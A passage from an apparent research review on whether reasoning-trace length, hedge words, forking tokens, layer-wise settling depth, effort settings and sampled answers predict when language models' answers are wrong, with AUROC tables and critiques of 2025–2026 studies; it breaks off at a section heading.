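Trace length only weakly predicted whether an answer was right in the models without reasoning training. Its AUROC averaged 0.57 to 0.63 for the larger Qwen2.5 chat model, depending on the prompt, and 0.56 to 0.57 for the smaller one. With one prompt, the smaller model's longer responses to factual questions were more often right than its shorter ones (an AUROC of 0.42). Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training changes how length relates to accuracy, as well as making responses longer.

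There were exceptions. With the five-guess prompt, length predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.759 for the larger chat model, higher than the 0.723 for R1-Distill. The prompt allowed a model to list fewer guesses when there were fewer possible answers, so its output may have been shorter when its confidence was high.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes that the link between output length and correctness depends on reasoning training. He tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so he could compare the two modes with the same parameters. On mathematics problems without answer options, output length predicted correctness equally well in both modes. It predicted correctness best in a model with no reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions, Althoubi reproduced Devic and colleagues'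 numbers. He attributes the difference in results to the answer format.

Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't undo its training, so the comparison between modes can't show that reasoning training is unnecessary. The result from the model without such training is better evidence. Both findings could be right. Any model has to write out a long calculation to solve a hard mathematics problem, whereas an ordinary chat model can give similarly short explanations for all medical questions, however unsure it is. Reasoning training may matter most for questions where writing more is optional.

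Althoubi also warns that a signal with a good AUROC may not improve decisions. He had eight models answer every problem eight times each and tried seven ways of weighting the votes by confidence. None reliably beat a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. Weighted and simple votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, so the weights could rarely help. Fu and colleagues got their large gains from a much stronger form of selection, keeping only the most confident tenth of 512 attempts.

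### Hard questions and long traces

Trace length might predict errors only because hard questions need more steps and also produce more wrong answers. If so, length would still help someone choose which answers to check, but it would reflect the difficulty of the question rather than how well the model had handled it.

Devic and colleagues tested this with 10,000 mathematics questions from DeepMath, a dataset sorted into difficulty levels using repeated ratings by GPT-4o. OpenThinker2's correct answers had longer traces at higher levels, so length partly reflects difficulty. But within each level, wrong answers still tended to have longer traces than right ones. Stated confidence also predicted correctness within each level.

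This makes it unlikely, though still possible, that difficulty is the whole explanation. Questions at the same level can still differ in difficulty, and a question that GPT-4o rates as easy may be hard for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues suggest other measures of difficulty, such as how long people take to solve a problem. A stricter test would compare many traces from one model on a single question, which would hold difficulty constant. Koriat dealt with a similar problem in his memory experiments by pairing words at random.

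### A length bias in training

The link between length and errors could also be a side effect of the training algorithm. Many reasoning models learn through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage A, which is positive if the answer earned more than the group's average reward and negative if it earned less. It then divides the advantage by the length of the answer:

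weight of each token = A / number of tokens.

Suppose half of the answers in a group are right, with an advantage of 1, and the rest are wrong, with an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.002 in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 in one of 5,000. Per token, training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short right answers more than long ones. A model trained this way could learn to write short right answers and long wrong ones even if length had nothing to do with doubt.

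Devic and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics problems with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division by length. Both runs rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the average AUROC across the ten datasets before and after about 200 training steps.

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.618 | 0.558 |
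| After Dr. GRPO | 0.569 | 0.591 |
| After GRPO | 0.559 | 0.585 |

Trace length improved at least as much without the division, so the length bias can't explain the improvement in this experiment. But the gains were small and uneven. With Dr. GRPO, about two thirds of the total gain came from the two datasets of short factual questions, and on one of these the AUROC rose only from 0.43 to 0.52, close to chance. The larger models may also have acquired the bias indirectly. Skywork-OR1's reinforcement learning used a corrected version of GRPO, but Devic and colleagues note that the model's tendency to write long wrong answers could come from the earlier steps that produced DeepSeek-R1.

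Stated confidence became worse at separating right from wrong answers on all ten datasets with both algorithms. Trace length became more informative with the same training, so stated confidence should have improved too if the model had based it mainly on length. Training that rewards only right answers can therefore improve a signal in the model's own text without making the model use that signal when it states its confidence.

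But reinforcement learning doesn't always make stated confidence worse. Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning, and with the number prompt its AUROC was 0.036 higher than R1-Distill's for both stated confidence and trace length. The 7-billion-parameter experiment had one run per algorithm and all its training was on mathematics, so it shows only that the two signals can diverge.

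### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues favor a third explanation, that traces grow long when the model often reaches points where it could continue in several directions. At these points the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the entropy is high. Researchers use the term "forking tokens" for the tokens that tend to appear there, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait".

To find them, Devic and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the places where a model had produced a given token. For each model and dataset, they kept the 50 tokens with the highest averages among those that appeared in at least 20 responses. They then counted how often these 50 tokens occurred in each response. The table compares the AUROC of this count with other scores, again averaged over the ten datasets. The figures for trace length differ slightly from the earlier ones because the models answered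 at temperature 1 in this experiment and at temperature 0 in the earlier results.

| Score | Qwen2.5-32B | OpenThinker2-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.595 | 0.728 | 0.693 |
| Count of 50 forking tokens | 0.586 | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| Count of the best single token | 0.579 | 0.724 | 0.702 |
| Sequence probability | 0.630 | 0.744 | 0.711 |

For the two reasoning models, counting forking tokens worked as well as counting all tokens, and counting a single word was often enough. On TriviaQA, the number of times OpenThinker2 wrote "maybe" had an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.810 for trace length, and "maybe" was the best single token on seven of the ten datasets. The single-word results are somewhat too favorable, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the best token for each dataset. But counting a fixed list of six markers, including "maybe", "however"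 and "or", came within 0.02 of trace length on average for all four larger reasoning models.

In the reasoning models, the number of forking tokens, such as "maybe", rose closely with trace length, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. This is weaker support for the explanation than it seems, because longer text contains more of almost every common word. The correlation would be high even if the model wrote more for some other reason. Adding the two counts together raised OpenThinker2's AUROC only to 0.739, so the combination adds almost nothing to either count alone.

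High entropy alone doesn't make a token useful for predicting errors. The 50 tokens with the highest entropy had average entropies of 1.93 to 2.32 in the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and only 1.15 to 1.45 in Skywork-OR1, yet their count predicted errors much better in Skywork-OR1. Qwen2.5's list includes words such as "Based", "Therefore" and "focuses", and a model may choose among such words for style. Skywork-OR1's list includes "perhaps" and "wait", which more often introduce another possible answer or a second look at a step.

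The small lead of sequence probability has a similar explanation. The probability here covers the whole response and isn't averaged per token, so it falls as the response gets longer, and much of the score therefore reflects trace length. For OpenThinker2, knowing the actual probabilities raised the AUROC by only 0.016, so a user who can't see them loses little by counting tokens instead.

### Other models and tasks

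Devic and colleagues caution that their results might depend on how Qwen2.5 was trained, since all their models come from that family. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested trace length in seven other models, including three closed models whose providers show users only summaries of the reasoning. The questions came from three multiple-choice sets: BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro. The table gives the AUROC of trace length.

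| Model | BBH | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 | 0.777 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.524 | 0.736 | 0.631 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.568 | 0.767 | 0.685 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.623 | 0.761 | 0.696 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.723 | 0.809 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.827 | 0.635 | 0.612 |

Pandey and colleagues describe trace length as inconsistent across models. In the table, it was nearly useless for Qwen3-14B on BBH and very informative for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions. But trace length was better than chance in all 21 cases, so the signal isn't limited to Qwen2.5 or to small open models. For every model except Gemini, it was weakest on BBH, possibly because BBH mixes different kinds of task, some of which need many steps even when they are easy.

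Trace length had an average AUROC of 0.696, and stated confidence had 0.745. Adding them gave 0.775, which agrees with Devic and colleagues' finding that the two complement each other. The sum also did better than semantic entropy calculated from ten sampled answers, which had an AUROC of 0.741 and took about ten times as much compute.

Trace length works poorly where a model gets most answers wrong, which is where users most need a sign of doubt. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, Devic and colleagues' four larger reasoning models answered 39% to 46% of the questions correctly, and trace length had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.60. On MMLU, where the models answered about 90% correctly, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.82. Stated confidence was also much weaker on SuperGPQA than on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63.

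Even where reasoning length is a good signal, it is weak evidence about any one answer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers, depending on the dataset, but the two groups overlapped substantially. They overlap partly because models differ in how much they usually write. A trace of 2,000 tokens may be short for one model and long for another, so each model needs its own cutoff. People's study times are likewise a better guide to differences within one person than between people.

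On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models on how completely and accurately they identified causal relationships in a text. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest. Most of the other models also scored slightly higher with longer traces, although the correlation was statistically significant for only two of them and below 0.2 for both. A task like this has many partial answers to find, so a longer trace can reflect a more thorough search rather than difficulty reaching a single answer.

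### Doubts and checks in the trace

If forking tokens matter because they express doubt, it should help to look at what the model does about the doubt. Pandey and colleagues propose the hedge-to-verify ratio, which compares the number of hedges in a trace, such as "maybe" or "not sure", with the number of phrases that introduce a check, such as "let me check":

ratio = hedges / (checks + 1).

A trace with six hedges and no checks has a ratio of 6, and one with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2. A program compiles a separate list of phrases for each model from 90 of that model's traces, without knowing which answers were right. The ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for trace length. Adding stated confidence raised the ratio's AUROC to 0.790 and trace length's to 0.775, but the difference between the two combinations across the 21 cases wasn't statistically significant.

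Traces without any hedges were a more useful group. They made up a quarter of all traces, and 96% of their answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. Short traces are less likely to contain a hedge, so choosing traces without hedges probably selects partly for length. It also depends heavily on the model's style, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53% of its visible traces and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 1%.

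Pandey and colleagues checked the 54 hedge-free answers that the datasets had marked wrong and attributed 46 of those marks to grading errors or ambiguous questions. They therefore put the true accuracy of the hedge-free answers at 99.4%. That figure is probably too high, because they didn't check the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which may have been marked right because of similar errors.

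Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied a wider range of behaviors in 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the models handled only text and others also handled images. GPT-4o labelled each response for behaviors such as planning, self-correction and admitting uncertainty. For each behavior, the researchers then calculated

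lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent.

Reasoning models admitted uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on model type and dataset, compared with 4% to 28% for models without reasoning training. Responses that admitted uncertainty were right less often, by 13.9 percentage points in text models and 16.1 in models that also handle images. Nyandwi and colleagues present this as a problem because reasoning training encourages a behavior that isn't associated with success. However, honest expressions of doubt should come with lower accuracy, which makes them useful for spotting wrong answers.

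A further test suggests that these admissions mostly reflect the difficulty of the question. Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared responses to the same problem. In reasoning mode, the accuracy of responses that admitted uncertainty was within 0.6 points of the others. A user who sees doubt in a trace can infer that the question is hard for the model, but not that this attempt is less likely to be correct than another.

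Self-correction had the opposite relationship with accuracy. Among responses to the same problem, those in which the reasoning model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often. Corrections make a trace longer, so extra length can come from an error that the model found and fixed. This is one reason to expect trace length to be a weaker guide when comparing attempts at the same problem than across different problems.

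One of the behaviors with the highest lift was expressing certainty that matched the strength of the reasoning. In the text models, accuracy was 99.6% when GPT-4o judged that the two matched and 20.0% when it judged that they didn't. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer when judging, so it could easily have found the reasoning overconfident because it knew the answer was wrong. This makes the comparison much less useful. Labels for admitted uncertainty are less vulnerable to this problem, since they depend only on whether the model expresses doubt somewhere in the text.

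A label that records only whether a trace contains a hedge doesn't distinguish one "maybe" from fifty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) counted hedges per 1,000 characters and compared right and wrong answers, controlling for the model, the question and the length of the trace. On the H-ARC puzzles, traces with wrong answers had 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than those with right answers. On a second set of reasoning problems, the estimated difference was larger but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The density of hedges may therefore help indicate whether a particular answer is wrong, even if the presence of a hedge doesn't.

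The certainty of individual statements in a reasoning trace can also be informative. In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu (2026) had five open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters write biographies. A language model labelled each factual sentence in their reasoning as speculation, low certainty or high certainty, and a separate procedure checked the facts against Wikipedia. The models included high-certainty facts in the finished biographies more often than less certain ones. High-certainty facts were also more often correct, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters.

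Xu then asked the models to judge whether each fact was true. They were more easily misled when given the whole trace than when given only the fact. This matters for stated confidence because a model that reports its confidence at the end of a trace has all of its own arguments for the answer in its context. A small separate model, trained to predict whether facts were correct, did best when given each fact with its supporting sentences. The trace therefore contained useful information that the original models didn't use well. Xu describes the results as preliminary, and they cover only biographies.

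### Effort measured by layer

Trace length counts every token equally, whether the model is copying a number or choosing the method for a proof. Some researchers instead measure how far into the network a token's prediction keeps changing. A model normally computes token probabilities only from its last layer's activations. The logit lens applies the same computation to an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. A model asked for the capital of Australia might favor "Sydney" in most layers and switch to "Canberra" near the end.

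*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer from which the most likely token no longer changes. In a model with layers numbered 0 to 32, a token that settles at layer 24 has a settling depth of 24/32, or 0.75. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares all the probabilities at each layer with the final ones, and measures effort as the share of a response's tokens for which the two become close only in the late layers.

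Whether a token settles early or late can depend on which of these definitions is used, as well as on the model. If "Canberra" leads from layer 10 but its probability keeps rising from 0.3 to 0.95, it settles early by the first definition and late by the second. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses another definition, the layer after which the final token stays among a fixed number of top candidates.

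Settling depth measures how many layers a token's prediction passes through before it stops changing. Unlike token count, it doesn't measure how much compute an answer took, since a token that settles at layer 5 of a dense model takes as many operations as one that settles at layer 30. In principle, settling depth could distinguish a long trace full of routine steps from a short one with several difficult choices.

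So far, the link with correctness looks consistent but weak. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) measured the layer at which five open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters committed to an answer. Models tended to commit later when they were wrong in 97% of the combinations of model and dataset, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. If half of the answers are right and the layers follow a normal distribution in each group, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. Most of the results would then be below the average AUROCs for trace length in the larger reasoning models. The comparison is indirect because the models and questions were different. Measuring settling depth also requires access to the activations, which users of closed models don't have.

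## What changes when the amount of reasoning is set from outside

When a reasoning model controls the length of its own reasoning, longer traces more often end in wrong answers. With many models, users and developers can also set the amount of reasoning, through a token limit or a choice of low, medium or high effort, and raising it often improves the answer. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed 20 scholarly references for each of 1,000 papers, once at low effort and once at high effort. The researchers could verify more of the high-effort references.

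### Length as a cue and as a means

Length is a cue to doubt when the model chooses it, and a means to a better answer when someone else raises it. The two roles predict opposite relationships between length and accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions at each of two effort settings:

| Effort | Trace length | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 tokens | 100 | 70 |
| Low | 900 tokens | 100 | 50 |
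| High | 2,000 tokens | 100 | 90 |
| High | 6,000 tokens | 100 | 70 |

Within each setting, the longer traces are right 20 percentage points less often. Short length predicts a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.60 at low effort and 0.66 at high effort. But high effort also raises overall accuracy from 60% to 80%. If a researcher combines all 400 answers, the AUROC falls to 0.44, and longer traces appear slightly more likely to be correct. Koriat's students produced the same mixture when they studied some words longer because the words were hard and others because they carried a reward.

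A trace can also get longer without gaining any useful reasoning. *U-Space* describes an experiment that kept the question and answer fixed and added filler to the trace. This raised uncertainty scores that add up a term for every token, even though the filler gave no reason for more doubt.

### Stated confidence with and without reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested how imposed reasoning affects stated confidence. They gave 270 open questions, mostly on facts and mathematics, to R1-Distill, the open 32-billion-parameter model that Devic and colleagues also tested. They wanted to know whether the model can directly report an internal estimate of its certainty or first has to write out possible answers. The second process would resemble semantic entropy, which requires sampling several answers.

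The program stopped each reasoning trace when it reached the budget. If the model started to finish early, the program added "Wait" and made it continue. All traces at a given budget therefore had about the same length, so the model couldn't use length to identify less reliable answers. It could use only the traces' contents, perhaps including how often "Wait" appeared.

Without reasoning, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, which is still far too high.

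Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy at similar token counts. Ten short answers without reasoning took about as many tokens in total as one answer with a short trace. The table gives AUROCs, with accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | No reasoning | About 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Factual | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
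| Mathematical | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy on them, so better answers can't explain why the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. On mathematics, the model needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning before its stated confidence came close to semantic entropy. That comparison is less exact because the two scores describe different sets of answers, and the answers used to compute semantic entropy were right only a quarter of the time.

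The ten answers Podolak and Verma used to compute semantic entropy involved no reasoning, yet their spread predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.88. The model's output probabilities contained useful information before it reasoned, but its stated confidence hardly reflected it. These results suggest that Podolak and Verma's conclusion that the model has no latent information about its uncertainty is too strong. The experiment doesn't establish whether the process that produced the stated confidence lacked access to that information or had access but didn't use it.

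### What another model can learn from the trace

If reasoning helps because it puts possible answers into the text, a different model should be able to judge the answer from the same text. Podolak and Verma gave R1-Distill's reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and then predicted which one R1-Distill would give. The researchers used the entropy of GPT-4o-mini's probabilities over the candidates as a measure of doubt. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-Distill's own stated confidence.

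GPT-4o-mini had no access to R1-Distill's activations or token probabilities. A score can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's own report, even without access to the model's internal states. Someone who can read the whole trace may learn little more by asking the model how confident it is.

R1-Distill may still have relied on more than the text. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently even though they separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Internal signals may also have influenced the trace as the model wrote it. R1-Distill was prompted to keep re-evaluating its confidence while reasoning, and one trace includes the remark "I'm not exactly sure". A reader can use such a remark without knowing what led the model to write it.

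The test also gave GPT-4o-mini an unfair advantage, because the list of candidates always included the correct answer. If R1-Distill considered only Canberra as the capital of Australia, the list would contain Canberra and "unknown". If it considered only Sydney, the list would contain Sydney, Canberra and "unknown". Wrong answers therefore tended to come with an extra candidate, which could raise the entropy. Without this help, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC would probably have been lower.

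Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had a new session of the same model read the original trace and state its confidence in the answer. When the prompt asked for flaws in the reasoning, calibration generally improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave confidences of 90% to 95% nearly twice as often. This is a weaker test of private access than one with a different model as the reader, because a new session of the same model can recompute many of the original activations from the text, while GPT-4o-mini can't recompute R1-Distill's.

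### Which parts of the reasoning help

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure, including AUROC, in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their advantage didn't always come from better answers. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and the ordinary model GLM-4 was right 64% of the time, but GLM-Z1 had lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

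These models differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, so Yoon and colleagues also edited the traces of a single model, R1-Distill. They used GPT-4.1 to remove the hedges in one version and the alternatives and backtracking in another, then had R1-Distill state its answer and confidence again after each edited trace. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
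|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

The edits hardly changed accuracy, so they mainly affected the stated confidence. This is stronger evidence that stated confidence depends on the text of the trace than a correlation would be. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most, leaving the calibration error slightly higher than with no reasoning. Reasoning that supports only the final answer seems to make the model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Explicit reasoning about confidence had a much smaller effect.

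Removing the hedges made the model overconfident but raised the AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model then stating almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%. This can't fully explain the increase, because merging levels can only lower the AUROC as long as accuracy rises from each level to the next. The ranking of some answers by confidence must therefore have changed. This may be because GPT-4.1 recognized some of the wrong answers and edited those traces differently.

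The last row also qualifies Podolak and Verma's result, because both come from the same model. Without reasoning, R1-Distill's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA and 0.618 on NonambigQA, both clearly better than chance. Podolak and Verma's figure of 0.56 must therefore depend partly on their particular questions and prompt.

Ordinary models can benefit from reasoning too. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning into the prompt, GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Its accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

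Making a reasoning model continue past its own stopping point was less useful. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to finished traces and found that calibration didn't necessarily improve. Podolak and Verma saw further gains on factual questions, but they prompted the model to keep reconsidering its confidence. The extra tokens probably help only if the model uses them to consider something new.

### When more reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

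Mei and colleagues tested low, medium and high effort in two closed models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They averaged the results over both models. Across five datasets, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average, but the effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning helped the models answer:

- On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and calibration error fell by 5.5%.
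- On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort setting. Because all of these answers are wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, that average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, so both models became more confident in answers that extra reasoning didn't correct.

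Choosing only these questions may make the effect look worse than it is overall. If confidence also rose on questions that the models always answered correctly, calibration would have improved there. Mei and colleagues report calibration error but not AUROC for the effort settings, so their results don't show whether stated confidence became worse at separating right from wrong answers. Confidence can become too high on average while the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers grows. This may be why Mei and colleagues seem to disagree with Podolak and Verma, whose questions included some from SimpleQA.

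Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that a model commits to an answer early and then mostly reasons in support of it. This would fit both Mei and colleagues' results and Yoon and colleagues' edited traces, but Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment gives it little support. It used 47 trick questions, and only the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered them with different amounts of reasoning. Calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, the opposite of what the title suggests. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning budget. These results can't all be right, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

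Extra reasoning can also make a model less likely to recognize that a question has no definite answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), the recognition rate fell from 77.1% with direct answers to 62.1% with the longest assigned reasoning. The same instructions lowered accuracy on ordinary control questions by less than 2 points. A long trace may contain so many arguments for one answer that an open question looks settled.

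Newer closed models also remain overconfident at higher effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested Claude and GPT-5 models on estimates such as how common a health condition is. The models gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, but only 9% to 44% did, depending on the model and effort setting. Higher effort made the ranges narrower but didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value.

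### A second answer instead of a longer one

A user can also spend extra compute on several separate answers to the same question. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. They took the most common answer and calculated

score = ½ × share of samples with that answer + ½ × their average stated confidence.

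If two samples both answer "B", with confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If one answers "A" with 90% confidence and the other answers "B" with 80%, the program picks one answer at random. If it picks "A", the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
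| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Output consistency, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A score combining stated confidence and output consistency did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals counted. Each signal must therefore contain information that the other lacks. The two were least correlated with few samples, which is also when combining them helped most.

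The large gain in mathematics depends partly on one small dataset. AIME has only 60 problems, and one of the models answered about 96% of them correctly, leaving only two or three wrong answers for calculating its AUROC. On the other two mathematics sets, the combined score with two samples averages 0.816, barely above the 0.812 for stated confidence with eight. The combined score still needs much less compute, since every sample requires another full trace.

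Output consistency was usually a weaker signal than stated confidence, but on law questions with eight samples it had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. On GSM8K, consistency had an AUROC of just 0.597 for Qwen3-30B, probably because the model, which was right about 95% of the time, repeated most of its few mistakes across samples.

Del and colleagues also compared low and high effort in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using the same total number of tokens. Output consistency was a much weaker signal at high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. One explanation is that a long trace already includes the search through alternatives that would otherwise show up as differences between samples. A consistency score may therefore need a different cutoff, or a different number of samples, at each effort setting.

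### Effort settings and length cutoffs

A cutoff on trace length has the same problem. In the example with 400 answers, a developer might use the low-effort results to mark every answer with more than 600 tokens as doubtful. At high effort, that rule would mark every answer, including the group that is 90% correct. If the developer assigned all the high-effort answers a confidence of 50%, the accuracy of the long low-effort traces, that figure would be 30 points too low on average. A cutoff of 4,000 tokens, chosen at high effort, would mark no answers at low effort.

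No study from 2026 seems to have directly tested whether a length cutoff from one effort setting works at another. The closest evidence comes from Althoubi, who fitted several signals on one benchmark, applied them to others, and found that length transferred worst.

The problem may be smaller where the effort setting hardly changes the length of the reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that traces on arithmetic problems were about equally long at low and high effort in the two models tested. The setting had a larger effect on logic problems, but still a small one compared with the differences between tasks. The paper concludes that the setting works mainly as an upper limit, and that training largely determines how much of the allowed length a model uses. In such a model, length would remain mostly a cue, although traces that reached the limit would all be equally long.

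Automatic effort control makes the length of a reasoning trace harder to interpret. If a system chooses the effort for each question without reporting it, a user can't tell whether a trace of 1,500 tokens is long for low effort or short for high effort. If the system gives hard questions more effort, long traces again indicate difficulty, but the extra reasoning also makes those answers more accurate. Whether answers with long traces are less accurate overall then depends on how well the system identifies hard questions and how much the extra reasoning helps.

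A developer who knows the reasoning setting can limit comparisons to traces from the same model at that setting. Stated confidence also needs to be checked separately at each setting, since Mei and colleagues found that its calibration changes with reasoning effort. A correction fitted to low-effort answers could leave the model overconfident at high effort on questions like those in SimpleQA.

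## What a stated confidence is computed from inside the model

Yoon and colleagues changed a model's stated confidence by editing its reasoning trace, so stated confidence depends partly on the text the model has written. But models also state different levels of confidence for short answers with no trace, and those differences must come from what the network computes as it processes the question and the answer. Kumaran and colleagues changed an open model's activations to test whether its stated confidence comes directly from its token probabilities, much as people may judge an answer by how easily it came to mind, or from a separate evaluation of the answer.

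### First-order and second-order accounts

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of theory about the source of confidence. In first-order theories, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision. For example, a person judging whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right gathers evidence for each direction, and the strength of that evidence determines both the choice and the confidence. In a language model, the corresponding signal is the probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

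On second-order accounts, confidence comes from a second process that evaluates the decision, using information partly independent of the signal that produced it. For instance, a language model might assess how well its finished answer fits the question. This evaluation may be inaccurate. People often become more confident in an option because they have chosen it, and Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence of a similar bias in language models.

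The two accounts make different predictions about errors. A first-order system chooses the answer with the strongest signal, so it can never rate another answer higher. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it can't detect its own errors at all. That seems too strong for open questions, which have many possible answers. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of only 0.2, and its probabilities are roughly calibrated, that number alone is enough to infer that the answer is probably wrong.

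Kumaran and colleagues also ask when a model forms its confidence. The model might compute it only when the prompt asks for a rating, which they call just-in-time computation, or it might evaluate its answers automatically and retrieve the result when asked, which they call cached retrieval.

### The token after the answer

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers from Google DeepMind, where all the researchers work. The model first answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and got 77% of them right. A new prompt then showed it each question and the answer it had given, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence classes, and "Confidence:". The model had to reply with one of the classes and no reasoning.

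A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If they influence the rating, the model must have computed at least part of its confidence before it processed the request. The activations at the final colon produce the first token of the reply, so they must contain the rating by the last layer.

The prompt that originally produced the answers gave the instructions for rating confidence before the question, so the activations in the second prompt are similar but not identical to those during the original generation. The model's ratings also differed between the two prompts, with a correlation of 0.63.

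### Steering, patching, noising and swapping

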